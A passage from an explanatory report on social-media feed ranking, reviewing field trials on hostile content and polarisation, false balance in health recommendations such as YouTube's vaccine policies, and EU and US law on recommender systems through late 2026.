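| Anger while using X (0–100 scale) | −5.1 points | +5.1 points |

Feelings moved in opposite directions in the two experiments, which is good evidence that hostile posts cause hostility. Almost three-quarters of participants reported no noticeable change in their experience of X, so it is unlikely that many gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The effects were similar for Democrats and Republicans.

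The sizes of these effects are much less certain. The interval for the improvement runs from 0.15 to 4.06 points. Removing nine-tenths of the hostile posts had about as large an effect as adding a quarter more, which could mean that the response is uneven or that the estimates are too imprecise to show its shape.

The 2.1 points reported by Piccardi and colleagues, who asked only how warmly people felt towards the other party, are not directly comparable with the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's 1.5. Stray and colleagues measured the gap between people's warmth towards each party.

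Participants also saw an unusual amount of political content. The researchers excluded anyone whose feed was less than 5 per cent political, and the final sample averaged 32 per cent, compared with about 7 per cent for a typical American Facebook user in 2020. Someone who sees few hostile posts has less to gain from their removal. The effect may also fade, since the changes in anger and sadness had disappeared by the post-experiment survey.

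Piccardi and colleagues found no significant loss of engagement and think any effect would be small, but their figures make the second claim less certain. People shown fewer hostile posts reposted 0.46 per cent of what they saw, compared with 0.74 per cent in the control group, and liked 4.15 per cent, compared with 4.96 per cent. These differences could be due to chance, but if they are real, reposting fell by 38 per cent, which a platform would certainly notice.

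### Limiting extreme accounts on Bluesky

Bluesky, a smaller network similar to X, lets outsiders write entire feed algorithms, whereas a browser extension can only rearrange what a platform supplies or add posts from elsewhere. In *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, Brady and colleagues (2026) used this feature to compare three feeds during the eight weeks around the 2024 American election. They recruited 2,000 Bluesky users who identified as Democrats or Republicans and gave each person a chronological feed, an engagement-based feed or a "diversified extremity" feed.

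The diversified feed still favoured posts that people were likely to engage with. Among political and social posts, however, it promoted constructive ones and demoted both toxic ones and those by "super posters", who post more than five times in 24 hours. Demoting super posters was meant to stop a small minority from setting the tone of the feed.

The researchers first tried a version of the formula on a week of Bluesky posts. It took the natural logarithm of a post's likes and multiplied it by a score for tone:

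tone = (0.965 × chance of being toxic + 1.02 × chance of being constructive) ÷ (chance of being toxic + chance of being constructive)

A post with an 80 per cent chance of being toxic and a 10 per cent chance of being constructive has a tone score of 0.971. A post with a 5 per cent chance of being toxic and a 70 per cent chance of being constructive scores 1.016, so it needs only about 735 likes to rank equally with the first post at 1,000 likes. The correction is mild, but it lowered the share of toxic posts in the top 250 from 4.3 to 2.8 per cent, close to the 2.9 per cent on Bluesky as a whole.

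In the main experiment, the feeds changed what people saw. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports that, before the election, moral outrage and political content were about 37 per cent more common in the engagement-based feed than in the chronological one, and nearly 80 per cent more common afterwards. The diversified feed contained less toxicity and outrage than the engagement-based feed.

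The redesigned feed did not contain more constructive discussion, although its formula rewarded it. One reason is that the super posters it demoted also wrote a lot of reasoned political argument, so limiting the most active accounts can remove some of the posts the feed was designed to promote. Another is that about a tenth of constructive posts also expressed moral outrage, which the engagement-based feed amplified.

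Brady and colleagues also asked participants how acceptable other Bluesky users would find it to post toxic political content, on a scale from −50 to 50. Participants with the engagement-based feed thought others would find it less acceptable, by about 5 points, than participants with the chronological feed did. This was surprising because a feed full of outrage might be expected to make outrage seem normal.

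The researchers then compared these guesses with what users themselves considered acceptable. Before the election, people with the chronological feed overestimated others' tolerance by about 2 points, and those with the engagement-based feed underestimated it by about 3. The diversified group was almost exactly right. (The university's press release reports the engagement-based group's error as an overestimate.) All of these errors are small on a 101-point scale. People made much larger errors when estimating how common toxic political posts were. Those with the chronological feed overestimated the share of such posts by about 33 percentage points.

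According to Northwestern University, the engagement-based feed also made people think their own side was more hostile towards the other party, especially after the election. This perception could matter over time if people copy what they believe is their group's attitude, but it is not a measure of the participants' own feelings.

The trial found little evidence that the redesigned feed reduces polarisation. Participants' views on abortion, immigration, guns, the environment, taxes and health care were about equally extreme with all three feeds, generally differing by no more than 1 point on a 100-point scale. Brady and colleagues treated hostility towards the other party as an exploratory outcome, and Northwestern's summary mentions no reduction in it.

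The trial was probably too small to find an effect. When the researchers first proposed it, a referee warned that the smallest effect it could detect was 0.10 standard deviations, several times larger than the effects found in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. The researchers later increased the sample, but only 1,475 people finished the study, about 490 for each feed.

People with the diversified feed enjoyed Bluesky more after the election than those with the engagement-based feed. Both groups logged in about equally often, but the researchers had required everyone to log in twice a day, so this is weak evidence that a platform could adopt the redesign without losing users. Bluesky's users also lean left, so a feed that suits them might not suit Facebook's more mixed audience.

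### Comparing the trials by what they changed

The trials differed in their measures and duration, so the table cannot show which design is best, but it does help separate changes in viewpoint from changes in tone. SD stands for standard deviations.

| What the feed added or removed | Trial | Time with the new feed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| More posts by opposing public figures | Bail and colleagues | 1 month | Republicans' opinions became more conservative |
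| More news from opposing outlets | Levy | About 2 months | Hostility fell by 0.03 SD |
| More news from left, centre and right | Stray and colleagues, Add News | About 3 months | Polarisation fell by 0.044 SD |
| More posts that defy party stereotypes | Stray and colleagues, Challenging Stereotypes | About 3 months | No significant change in polarisation |
| More posts that both parties might value | Stray and colleagues, Diverse Approval | About 3 months | No significant change in polarisation |
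| More civil posts | Stray and colleagues, civil posts up | About 4 months | No significant change in polarisation |
| More civil posts and fewer hostile ones | Stray and colleagues, civil posts up and hostile posts down | About 4 months | Polarisation fell by 0.042 SD |
| Fewer hostile posts | Piccardi and colleagues | 7 days | Warmth towards the other party rose by 2.1 points |
| Fewer toxic posts and fewer by super posters | Brady and colleagues | 8 weeks | No change in how extreme opinions were |

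Reducing hostility in feeds has the most consistent support. Two trials found that it improved feelings between the parties, and Piccardi and colleagues also found that adding hostile posts worsened them. News also has support from two trials. Posts by opposing politicians and commentators have the least support, though the only trial of them in the table did not report on hostility.

These findings also make a general backfire effect less likely. None of the algorithms in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge significantly increased polarisation, even though three of them added political posts or news that people had not asked for. But those three mostly selected moderate or reliable sources, so the findings don't rule out a backfire from a feed that shows people the other side's most combative politicians.

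### How close the trials came to a fairness rule

None of the field trials in the table tested the kind of exposure constraint described earlier. Several used quotas, but for something else or in a looser form.

Challenging Stereotypes came closest to fair exposure. It filled about a fifth of the feed with selected posts, alternating between liberal and conservative, so each side received roughly a tenth of the feed. But it did not account for how many people would look at each position in the feed, and it excluded strongly partisan posts. It also deliberately chose posts that were untypical of their side, which a conservative who wanted liberals to hear the ordinary conservative case would not consider fair.

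Add News drew a quarter of its posts from left-leaning outlets, a quarter from right-leaning ones and half from the centre. It then selected the posts that best matched each person's interests, without checking that the selection kept this balance. Its 15 per cent limit was also a maximum. Diverse Approval set a minimum of 15 per cent for political and social posts, but it reserved no share for either side.

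Brady and colleagues originally planned something much closer to an exposure constraint. In their first proposal to *Nature*, at most 75 per cent of the partisan content in the redesigned feed would lean towards the user's own side and at least 25 per cent would lean the other way. They intended the feed to be representative of what people post, but referees doubted that it would be. One suggested selecting political posts more randomly, and noted that a representative feed might be the most polarising of the three. The scoring formula for the final experiment contains no political quota.

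Researchers remain interested in feeds that sometimes show users views they disagree with. In February 2026 the University of Rochester publicised a study suggesting that algorithm design might reduce echo chambers and polarisation. A field trial of an exposure constraint would still have to be large. Even with all five algorithms combined, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge could not reliably detect a reduction smaller than about 0.034 standard deviations, which is slightly more than Levy found. To test a single quota for an effect of that size, researchers would need several thousand people to use the new feed for months, and even more people to test whether news and politicians' posts have different effects.

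## Whether health recommendations should show competing views

An exposure constraint gives each viewpoint a share of the feed, whether or not it is true. That is part of its appeal in politics, because few people want a platform to decide which party is right about tax. But the same rule can mislead viewers about health. If one video says that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism and the next says that it doesn't, a viewer may conclude that doctors are divided, although decades of research have found no link.

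False balance means giving a refuted claim the same weight as a well-supported one. It helped spread the MMR scare in Britain after 1998, when the gastroenterologist Andrew Wakefield speculated in *The Lancet* about a link between the vaccine and autism. According to *A dangerous balancing act*, campaigners urged journalists with no scientific training to report "both sides". By 2000 the vaccine accounted for 10 per cent of British science stories, and non-science journalists had written more than 80 per cent of those.

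### What false balance does to readers

In *The effect of falsely balanced reporting of the autism-vaccine controversy* (2013), 320 American undergraduates read one of four articles. One gave claims for and against a link between vaccines and autism, two each gave only one side, and the fourth was unrelated to health. Those who read the balanced article were less certain that vaccines are safe and less likely to say they would vaccinate their future children. Dixon and Clarke (2013), in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, used the same kinds of article with 327 people and found that the balanced article also made readers more likely to think experts were divided.

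An obvious remedy is to show both sides but say how many experts support each. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested this with economics. All 393 participants saw the exact percentages of economists on a panel who agreed or disagreed with a statement, and some also read one comment from each side. On a carbon tax, 93 per cent of the panel agreed and 2 per cent disagreed, so with one comment per side, the dissenting view got more than 46 times as much space relative to its support as the majority view.

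People who read the comments saw less agreement among the experts, even though the true figures were on the same screen. They were also less likely to think the experts agreed enough to guide government policy. But the comments had these effects almost entirely on questions where the economists did agree, which suggests that showing both sides does little harm when experts are divided.

A platform might instead give the refuted claim a smaller share of recommendations. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) reports three experiments in which 887 people, nearly all German students, watched a mock television debate about vaccinating against an invented disease. Some saw three advocates for the scientific position debate three vaccine deniers, while others saw five advocates debate one denier. The debate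 lowered support for the vaccine and willingness to have it, and outnumbering the denier did not reliably reduce these effects.

The researchers changed the number of guests but kept the number of arguments the same, so the lone denier made every argument that three deniers would have made between them. A feed with fewer anti-vaccine videos would normally also contain fewer anti-vaccine arguments, so the experiment doesn't quite test a smaller quota.

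Direct rebuttals worked better than a warning about false balance given before the debate. In the third experiment, after controlling for other factors, rebuttals explained about 13 per cent of the variation in how much people's willingness to be vaccinated changed, while the warning explained about 2 per cent. This suggests that a recommender may be more effective if it shows one video answering the specific claim a viewer has just heard than if it shows several general videos in favour of vaccination.

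Each of these experiments used a single article, debate or set of comments. None used health search results or a recommender. A recommender could do more harm by repeating a claim every day, or less because people scroll past it.

### Alternatives to equal exposure

One alternative is for the platform to decide which hospitals, health agencies and clinicians are credible and rank their videos first. This is practical because staff can vet a channel once instead of checking every video it posts. However, qualified people sometimes make bad claims, and credible speakers don't always persuade people. Panizza, Ronzani and colleagues (2023), in *Medical Expert Endorsement Fails to Reduce Vaccine Hesitancy in U.K. Residents*, found that adding expert endorsements to messages correcting myths about Covid-19 vaccines did not reduce hesitancy.

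Ranking by the quality of evidence means judging the claim instead of the speaker. Software would identify a video's main claim, retrieve the relevant research and score how well the claim matches it. *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026) notes that automated fact-checking of public-health claims commonly works this way.

A platform can use a reliability score alongside its predictions of what people will watch. Suppose it multiplies the chance that a parent will watch a video by a reliability score between 0 and 1. A gripping but misleading story gets 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, a dull hospital lecture gets 0.2 × 1 = 0.20, and a lively, accurate talk by a paediatrician gets 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The talk ranks far above the other two, while the lecture ranks only slightly above the story. Reliability is difficult to score, especially for videos about new diseases with little research or personal stories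 that make no checkable claim.

A platform could also show a variety of sources, but only within the range of credible opinion. This would be an exposure constraint for which only credible sources qualify. A paediatrician, a statistician and a parent who once had doubts could all appear and disagree about how to talk to worried families or how to handle side effects, but nobody would be guaranteed a place for a refuted claim.

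The least intrusive option is to add context to popular claims without changing the ranking. In *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines*, van der Linden, Clarke and Maibach (2015) compared 163 American adults who saw a statement of the medical consensus with 43 who did not. On average, the first group estimated agreement among scientists at 90 per cent, compared with 84 per cent in the second group. The first group were also less inclined to believe that vaccines cause autism.

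The statement may have worked better than Koehler's percentages because participants did not see an opposing expert beside it. Koehler cites research in which figures about the consensus offset false balance more when shown with a photograph of scientists. Community Notes can add context, although disagreement among its raters can keep a note about vaccines from appearing.

### How YouTube selects health sources

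YouTube mainly uses the authority of the source to decide which health videos to highlight. When someone searches for certain health conditions, it may show a "shelf" of videos from sources it considers high quality. It may also describe the source in a panel under a health video. YouTube chose the sources using principles from experts convened by the US National Academy of Medicine.

In the United States, Britain and several other countries, YouTube accepts government bodies, public health departments and accredited hospitals without an application. Other channels must apply through a licensed doctor, nurse, psychologist, therapist or clinical social worker. These channels must also focus on health and have at least 1,500 hours of public viewing in the past year, or 1.5 million views of short videos in 90 days. Drug companies and health insurers cannot apply. An epidemiologist who runs a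 channel alone and has no clinical licence cannot apply either, however good the channel's evidence is.

The shelf is separate from the ordinary results. Scientific American reported that critics objected to this separation when YouTube introduced the shelf. Joan Donovan, then at Harvard, added that many people never see the search page because they reach misleading videos through links on other platforms.

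YouTube's *Medical misinformation policy* also bans content that poses a serious risk of egregious harm by contradicting local health authorities' guidance, such as the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism. People may still describe their own experiences with vaccines, and YouTube may make exceptions for campaign speeches, legislative hearings and debates about current government action.

### What audits have found

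Researchers audit health recommendations using sock puppets, automated accounts that imitate users. *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* summarises earlier audits in which a person's viewing history changed how much misinformation YouTube's search returned, particularly about vaccines. Other audits found vaccine misinformation on shopping sites. These platforms have since changed, so the audits are evidence that personalisation can spread false health claims, but weaker evidence that it still does.

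Recent work has paid more attention to TikTok. *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026) examined its search results on breast cancer and found that the wording of a question affects the answers. This matters because an anxious patient may type a fear instead of a neutral question. *AutoLike* (2025) describes a way to audit TikTok's recommendations on a chosen topic, such as mental health. It cites a campaign group's finding that TikTok recommended material about suicide and eating disorders to accounts set up as teenagers.

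Systematic reviews cited in the breast-cancer audit estimate that 20 to 87 per cent of health posts contain misinformation, depending on the platform and topic. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) adds that such audits are hard to reproduce and that their findings soon go out of date. The newer TikTok studies can't show whether YouTube's health shelf has changed what a vaccine sceptic sees on YouTube.

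### One parent and five videos

Suppose a parent has watched five videos by people who doubt the MMR vaccine. The table shows what each approach might recommend next. The last column applies the same approaches to a question that did divide experts in 2021, whether healthy young adults needed a Covid-19 booster.

| Approach | Does the MMR vaccine cause autism? | Does a healthy 20-year-old need a booster? |
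|---|---|---|
| Predicted engagement | More videos like the first five | More from whichever side the viewer has watched |
| Equal exposure | One video saying yes for each one saying no | Equal time for supporters and doubters |
| Authority of the source | Hospitals and health agencies | The official recommendation, perhaps without the dissent |
| Quality of evidence | Clear accounts of the large studies, whoever made them | Trial results for that age group, including the gaps |
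| Diverse credible sources | A paediatrician, a statistician and a parent who changed their mind | Specialists on both sides |
| Added context | More videos like the first five, with a note on the research | The viewer's usual videos, with a note that experts disagree |

For this parent, equal exposure might be an improvement, because half the new videos would be accurate. But the same rule would harm parents who had no doubts, because half of their vaccine recommendations would now repeat a refuted claim. A platform could limit that harm by showing accurate answers only to people who have already watched the false claim.

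YouTube's present system would help this parent less than the table suggests. Viewing history doesn't trigger the health features, so watching five sceptical videos won't put the shelf on the home page. It would appear only if the parent searched for a relevant condition. If the parent instead played the next recommended video, they might see a panel describing who made it, but nothing about whether its claims were true.

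Equal exposure looks much more reasonable for vaccine boosters. *Expertise, Disagreement, and Trust in Vaccine Science and Policy* reports that prominent vaccine regulators left the US Food and Drug Administration after it authorised boosters for young, healthy adults without efforts to collect more data. A feed that showed only the official position would have hidden a real disagreement among specialists.

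Some health claims point to different decisions without contradicting each other. *Conflicting health information* gives the example of coffee, which might be bad for the heart but help to prevent type 2 diabetes. A person deciding whether to drink coffee needs both claims. A platform that treated one of them as misinformation because it pointed to a different decision would leave people worse informed.

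Admitting uncertainty also doesn't have to imply that experts disagree. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) covers 48 experiments and separates disagreement among experts from other kinds of uncertainty, such as the technical kind expressed by a margin of error. A video can say that a vaccine prevents between 60 and 80 per cent of cases without featuring someone who argues that it prevents none.

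### When the health authority is in dispute

Ranking health content by authority is only as reliable as the authorities themselves. The United States has become a difficult case since Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, took charge of the health department. In 2025, at his direction, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, changed its website, which had stated that vaccines don't cause autism. The CDC now claims on the site that studies "have not ruled out the possibility" that infant vaccines contribute to autism, and that health authorities have ignored studies supporting a link.

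*CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines* (2026) tested the effect on 2,989 American adults, who read the old text, the new text or neither. According to *Words matter*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, those who read the new text judged vaccines riskier, were less willing to have recommended ones and trusted the CDC less. The effect was similar whatever people's politics. The experiment measured intentions after a single reading, so it doesn't show how many people would skip a vaccine.

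In the new text, the authority itself creates false balance. A recommender that automatically promoted government sources could therefore spread the confusion it was meant to prevent.

The official vaccine schedule is also in dispute. In January 2026 the CDC changed its childhood recommendations to resemble Denmark's, according to Techdirt, a technology blog sharply critical of Kennedy. Techdirt's *U.S. District Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Against RFK, HHS* (2026) reports that in March a federal court blocked the changes and put Kennedy's appointments to the vaccine advisory committee on hold, in a case brought by the American Academy of Pediatrics and others. President Trump then signed an executive order recommending fewer vaccines for most children, according to Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule*.

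The government appealed the court's decision. The appeal judges questioned the order on the committee, and one judge could not tell what authority it rested on, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*. A platform that promised to follow official guidance would have had to choose between an agency, a court and a president within a year.

YouTube now depends more on such guidance. An earlier version of its policy used both local health authorities and the World Health Organization (WHO) as benchmarks, but the current one names only local authorities. YouTube had already warned in the earlier version that its rules could change when official guidance did. So far it has kept its ban on claiming that MMR causes autism, despite the CDC's change of wording.

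### YouTube's retired pandemic rules

Authorities and platforms can also err without political pressure, because evidence changes. YouTube's earlier policy banned claims that vaccines do not reduce transmission or the risk of catching a disease. Protection against Covid-19 infection faded within months of vaccination, and a scientist who discussed this carelessly could have come close to breaking the rule. The current policy bans the broader claim that vaccines do nothing to prevent disease, and that passage no longer mentions transmission.

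YouTube retired its separate Covid-19 rules in 2024, citing the reduced burden of the disease rather than any fault in the rules. In September 2025 its parent company, Alphabet, offered creators a way to return to the platform if they had been banned under rules that no longer applied. CBS News' *YouTube to start bringing back accounts of creators banned for misinformation* reports Alphabet's allegation that Biden administration officials had pressed it to remove pandemic videos that did not break its rules.

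Raskin (2025), the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, replied that testimony from YouTube's own employees contradicted that account. Alphabet wrote its letter under a Republican administration whose allies had spent years attacking the company's moderation, so the letter could itself be a response to political pressure. Either way, a company that lets governments define health misinformation gives each new government a reason to pressure it.

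Pressure can also come from colleagues. *Expertise, Disagreement, and Trust in Vaccine Science and Policy* argues that experts who hold a minority view may keep quiet, or even agree in public, to avoid the consequences of dissent. Public statements would then make the consensus look firmer than it is, and a recommender that hid dissenting videos would worsen the problem.

These are good reasons to be more cautious about removing videos than about ranking them lower. If an authority is wrong, people can still find a video further down the list, but a deleted one can't help correct the mistake. They are weaker reasons for equal exposure, because the chance that an authority is wrong about some questions doesn't make every claim it rejects equally likely to be right.

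### Evidence standards and plural sources

One response to unreliable authorities is to require them to give reasons. The researchers behind the CDC experiment recommend that health agencies openly document changes to their messages, match them to the existing evidence and, where possible, test them before release (University of Copenhagen, *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism*, 2026). A platform could apply a similar standard by changing its ranking when an agency cited new research that justified the change, but not merely because the agency had new wording or a new leader. Someone at the platform would still have to judge the research, which relying on authorities was supposed to avoid.

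Another reply is that platforms could consult several authorities. Suppose a platform followed the majority view of five bodies from different countries. If each had a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, and their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. If all five relied on the same study, they would all be wrong together, and the figure would still be 10 per cent. Using several sources therefore protects well against interference by one government, but much less against a mistake shared by the whole profession.

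Journalists already use this method. *Paracetamol in pregnancy* (2026) criticises coverage of a September 2025 American announcement for presenting President Trump's warnings about the drug and scientists' rebuttals as two equal sides. It praises an article in *Nature* for quoting several independent experts on the lack of evidence that the drug causes harm. A recommender could likewise show news of a political announcement alongside independent assessments of the evidence.

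The platform could also take account of disagreement between the bodies. If four of the five rejected a claim, it could rank accurate explanations first and mention the exception. If they split three to two, it could show the best case for each position. The split might reflect different circumstances, since countries can recommend different vaccines while agreeing on the science. When the CDC copied Denmark's schedule, a Danish official pointed out that Denmark has universal free health care and fewer serious outcomes from the diseases it does not vaccinate against. A feed could therefore fairly show competing views on whether the United States should follow Denmark, even if it did not guarantee a place to the claim that MMR causes autism.

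## Whether law should require diversity, user choice or neither

European Union law requires the largest platforms to explain how they rank posts, offer a feed that isn't based on profiling and reduce risks to public debate. It does not require them to balance the opinions in a feed, and American courts would probably strike down a law that did. Some people want legislators to decide what a healthy feed must contain. Others would strengthen users' right to pick a feed, and still others would leave ranking to the companies and their competitors.

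### The argument for each policy

The case for a mandate is partly that feeds can harm people who have no control over them. Someone who enjoys reading contempt for the other party may go on to threaten a local councillor, who can't prevent this by changing their own phone settings. Competition is another reason. If only one platform curbs hostile posts, it may lose users' time to its rivals, as the toxic-content experiment suggested, and a common rule removes that disadvantage.

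A law could require a specific outcome, for example that a quarter of political posts come from the other side, or it could require platforms to find and reduce risks by whatever means they choose. In *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026), EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, favours a broad duty. It argues that design shapes what people see and affects how they take part in democratic life, and it wants the law to impose "structural fairness" on companies.

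Supporters of user choice point out that people disagree about what makes a good feed. With choice, a football fan who wants to be left alone and a deliberative democrat who wants both sides of every question can each have the feed they want, without a regulator deciding between them. The state would only have to check that the switch between feeds works, which is much easier than checking that a feed is balanced.

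The argument for leaving ranking alone is partly about freedom of speech. Ranking is like an editor's choice of what goes on a front page, and a government with the power to make that choice fairer could also use it to favour itself. The trials in earlier sections also found little evidence that ordinary ranking makes people hate their opponents within a few months. Companies can also build remedies without being legally required to, as one did with Community Notes, although that system has faults.

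Apple, Google and TikTok all told the European Commission that existing law already covers the harms of manipulative design, according to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. The think tank concedes that this argument has some surface appeal because the rules overlap.

The case for doing nothing is weak where it relies on competition, because someone who leaves Instagram can't take their friends along. Franck and Peitz (2026), in *Recommendation Power*, describe a platform that knows more than its users and is a bottleneck, so it can steer their choices. They find that the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest technology companies, limits some uses of this power but doesn't regulate the power itself.

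### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's main law on recommenders is the Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in 2022. Its strictest duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

| Article | Platforms | Duty | What the law leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | All but the smallest | State the main ranking criteria and the reasons for their relative importance, and make any ranking options easy to reach | How precise the explanation must be |
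| 34 | The largest | Assess risks every year, including risks to civic discourse, elections and media pluralism | How large a risk must be to count |
| 35 | The largest | Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks | Which measures, though changing the recommender is one option |
| 38 | The largest | Offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling | What that version shows |

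Article 27 requires platforms to give reasons but not numerical weights. A platform can explain that it considers how likely someone is to comment without disclosing how much that counts. X has disclosed that a predicted reply counts ten times as much as a predicted like.

Articles 34 and 35 come closest to a duty to reduce polarisation, but the evidence makes them hard to apply. Suppose the Commission asked Facebook to adopt the ranking from the Prosocial Ranking Challenge that promoted civil posts and demoted hostile ones. Meta could reply that the requirement would be disproportionate, because the ranking reduced polarisation only slightly and also cut time on Facebook. The Commission could answer that a small effect on each voter adds up to a large one across Europe. The wording of the two articles does not settle which of them would be right.

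A feed without profiling isn't necessarily varied. A platform can comply with Article 38 by showing the newest posts from accounts a person follows, which keeps any echo chamber the person has built. It can also show everyone whatever is popular. TikTok's feed without profiling shows popular videos from the user's area and around the world. On the mostly left-wing platform imagined earlier, a popularity feed would put the post mocking conservatives first for everyone, including conservatives.

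### Enforcement up to December 2026

The Commission's first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for the company's verification badges, its advertising library and its obstruction of researchers who wanted public data, not for how it ordered posts. In January 2026 the Commission extended a separate investigation of X to its recommender, which the company was moving to its Grok AI model. It had also opened an investigation in December 2024 into TikTok's handling of election risks, after Romania annulled the first round of a presidential election.

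The most direct challenge to a ranking system so far concerns mental health. On 6 November 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's "For You" feed breaches Articles 34 and 35. Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the problem is repetition, because the feed recommends more of whatever a person has interacted with and can produce long runs of videos about sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission had already issued preliminary findings about TikTok's addictive design in February and its protection of minors in July.

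The EU's case against TikTok is its first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based ranking, officials told journalists (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*). TikTok had listed some of the risks in its own assessments, but the investigators concluded that it had not analysed them properly. The company can still contest the findings. If they stand, it faces a fine of up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue.

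TikTok could respond by limiting how many similar videos appear in a row, which would be a kind of diversity rule that doesn't require anyone to label viewpoints. The Commission would find it harder to make the same case about political videos, because it would have to show that they damage civic discourse. Twenty videos in a row about self-harm are plausibly dangerous to a depressed teenager, but a committed party supporter may want to see that many from their party.

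In the Netherlands, the campaign group Bits of Freedom sued Meta over how hard it was to choose a feed without profiling on Facebook and Instagram. Users had to search for the option, and the apps went back to the personalised feed when people closed them. In October 2025, shortly before a general election, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make the option easy to find and to stop undoing the user's choice. It set a penalty of €100,000 for each day Meta failed to comply, up to €5 million.

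Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) ("from now on the choice is yours, not Meta's") reports that the group has won twice against Meta. Its staff then spent months using Meta's apps more than they ever had, to check whether the company was obeying. The case shows that a right to choose can be enforced without anyone defining balance, but also that a company can easily comply with the letter of Article 38 while making the alternative a nuisance to use.

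### What the Digital Fairness Act means by fairness

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act*, proposed on 11 November 2026, uses "fairness" to mean how businesses treat consumers, which differs from its meaning in the rest of this debate. The Commission lists the Act's subjects as dark patterns (interfaces that trick people), influencer marketing, unfair personalisation, practices that push people to spend, addictive design, pricing and contracts, but not viewpoint diversity. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, think the title is wrong because the law would also cover shops and other offline trade. They would call it the Unfair Commercial Practices Regulation.

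It is still relevant to feeds because, under Article 3, continuing to use a service would count as a "transactional decision". Consumer law could therefore apply to a free app that keeps people scrolling, even if they buy nothing. Article 17 deals with addictive features. *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) gives the examples of endless scrolling, automatic playback, daily streaks and misleading notifications, and notes that the Commission could add others later. These features affect how easily a person stops, but switching off endless scrolling would not change the order of the posts.

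For adults, the main protection is the option to turn such features off. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) reports that the Commission considered having them off by default for everyone but rejected this, partly because it might disrupt business models. Another reason, given by the EU's digital commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, is that many adults like some of these features, such as streaks for exercise or language learning. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, expects a new "stupid cookie banner" that people must click through on every app. She also pointed out that the technology companies had asked for exactly this arrangement.

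The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026, would give children more protection by banning addictive features for them. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that these two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions. The European Parliament had gone further in a non-binding text, which asked for a ban on engagement-based recommenders for minors (Digital Fairness Act Newsletter, *European Parliament Adopts Protection of Minors Online Report*).

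The proposal would also ban ten deceptive practices outright, including repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision and deliberately complicated ways to refuse. This might help people who want a different feed, since a platform that kept asking them to return to the personalised one could violate the ban. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* explains that the DSA's own ban on manipulative interfaces doesn't apply where consumer or data protection law already does, which is one answer to the companies' claim that existing rules are enough. The new ban would apply to every business with an online interface.

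The proposal comes closest to politics in its rules on advertising. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that Article 12 would stop businesses from using sensitive personal data, including political opinions, to target advertisements. Large platforms already face this rule under the DSA. Most other personalised advertising would remain legal, which is the first complaint in Meineck's *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist* (2026; roughly, "five reasons why the Act is a pushover"). The proposal offers little to anyone who thinks that financial incentives must change first.

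The Commission estimates that its measures would prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, a figure that includes the value of lost time and covers the whole range of practices. The Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions, and the rules would not apply until 12 months after the law came into force. The accompanying reforms would let the Commission fine companies up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover.

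### Media law in Europe and free speech in America

European countries have long required broadcasters to be impartial or to reflect a range of opinion. Germany has extended a weaker duty to online platforms. Since 2020, its Interstate Media Treaty has barred large intermediaries from discriminating against journalistic content whose visibility they influence particularly strongly. An intermediary discriminates if, without good reason, it systematically departs from its own published criteria or systematically obstructs an outlet.

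This is creator-side fairness, which requires a platform to apply the same rules to every outlet but not to give them equal exposure. A platform that ranked every article by predicted engagement would meet that requirement even if conservative papers got three times the exposure of liberal ones, but not if its owner quietly halved the reach of liberal papers. The European Media Freedom Act also protects outlets by generally requiring the largest platforms to warn a recognised news organisation, and give it 24 hours to reply, before restricting its content for breaking their terms. Neither law gives readers a right to see opposing views.

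From 1949 to 1987, the fairness doctrine in the United States required radio and television stations to cover controversial issues and air contrasting views. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1969 because there were too few frequencies for everyone who wanted one. But in 1974 the court struck down a Florida law that gave politicians a right to reply in newspapers, because it interfered with editors' judgement.

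Feeds look more like newspapers under the US Supreme Court's reasoning in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). The case concerned a Florida law and a related Texas law, which was close to a viewpoint-fairness law and barred large platforms from denying posts "equal access or visibility" because of their viewpoint. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a platform engages in expressive activity when it chooses and orders other people's posts by its own standards, and that a government may not override those choices to improve the balance of debate. An American law that imposed exposure constraints on political viewpoints would conflict directly with that reasoning.

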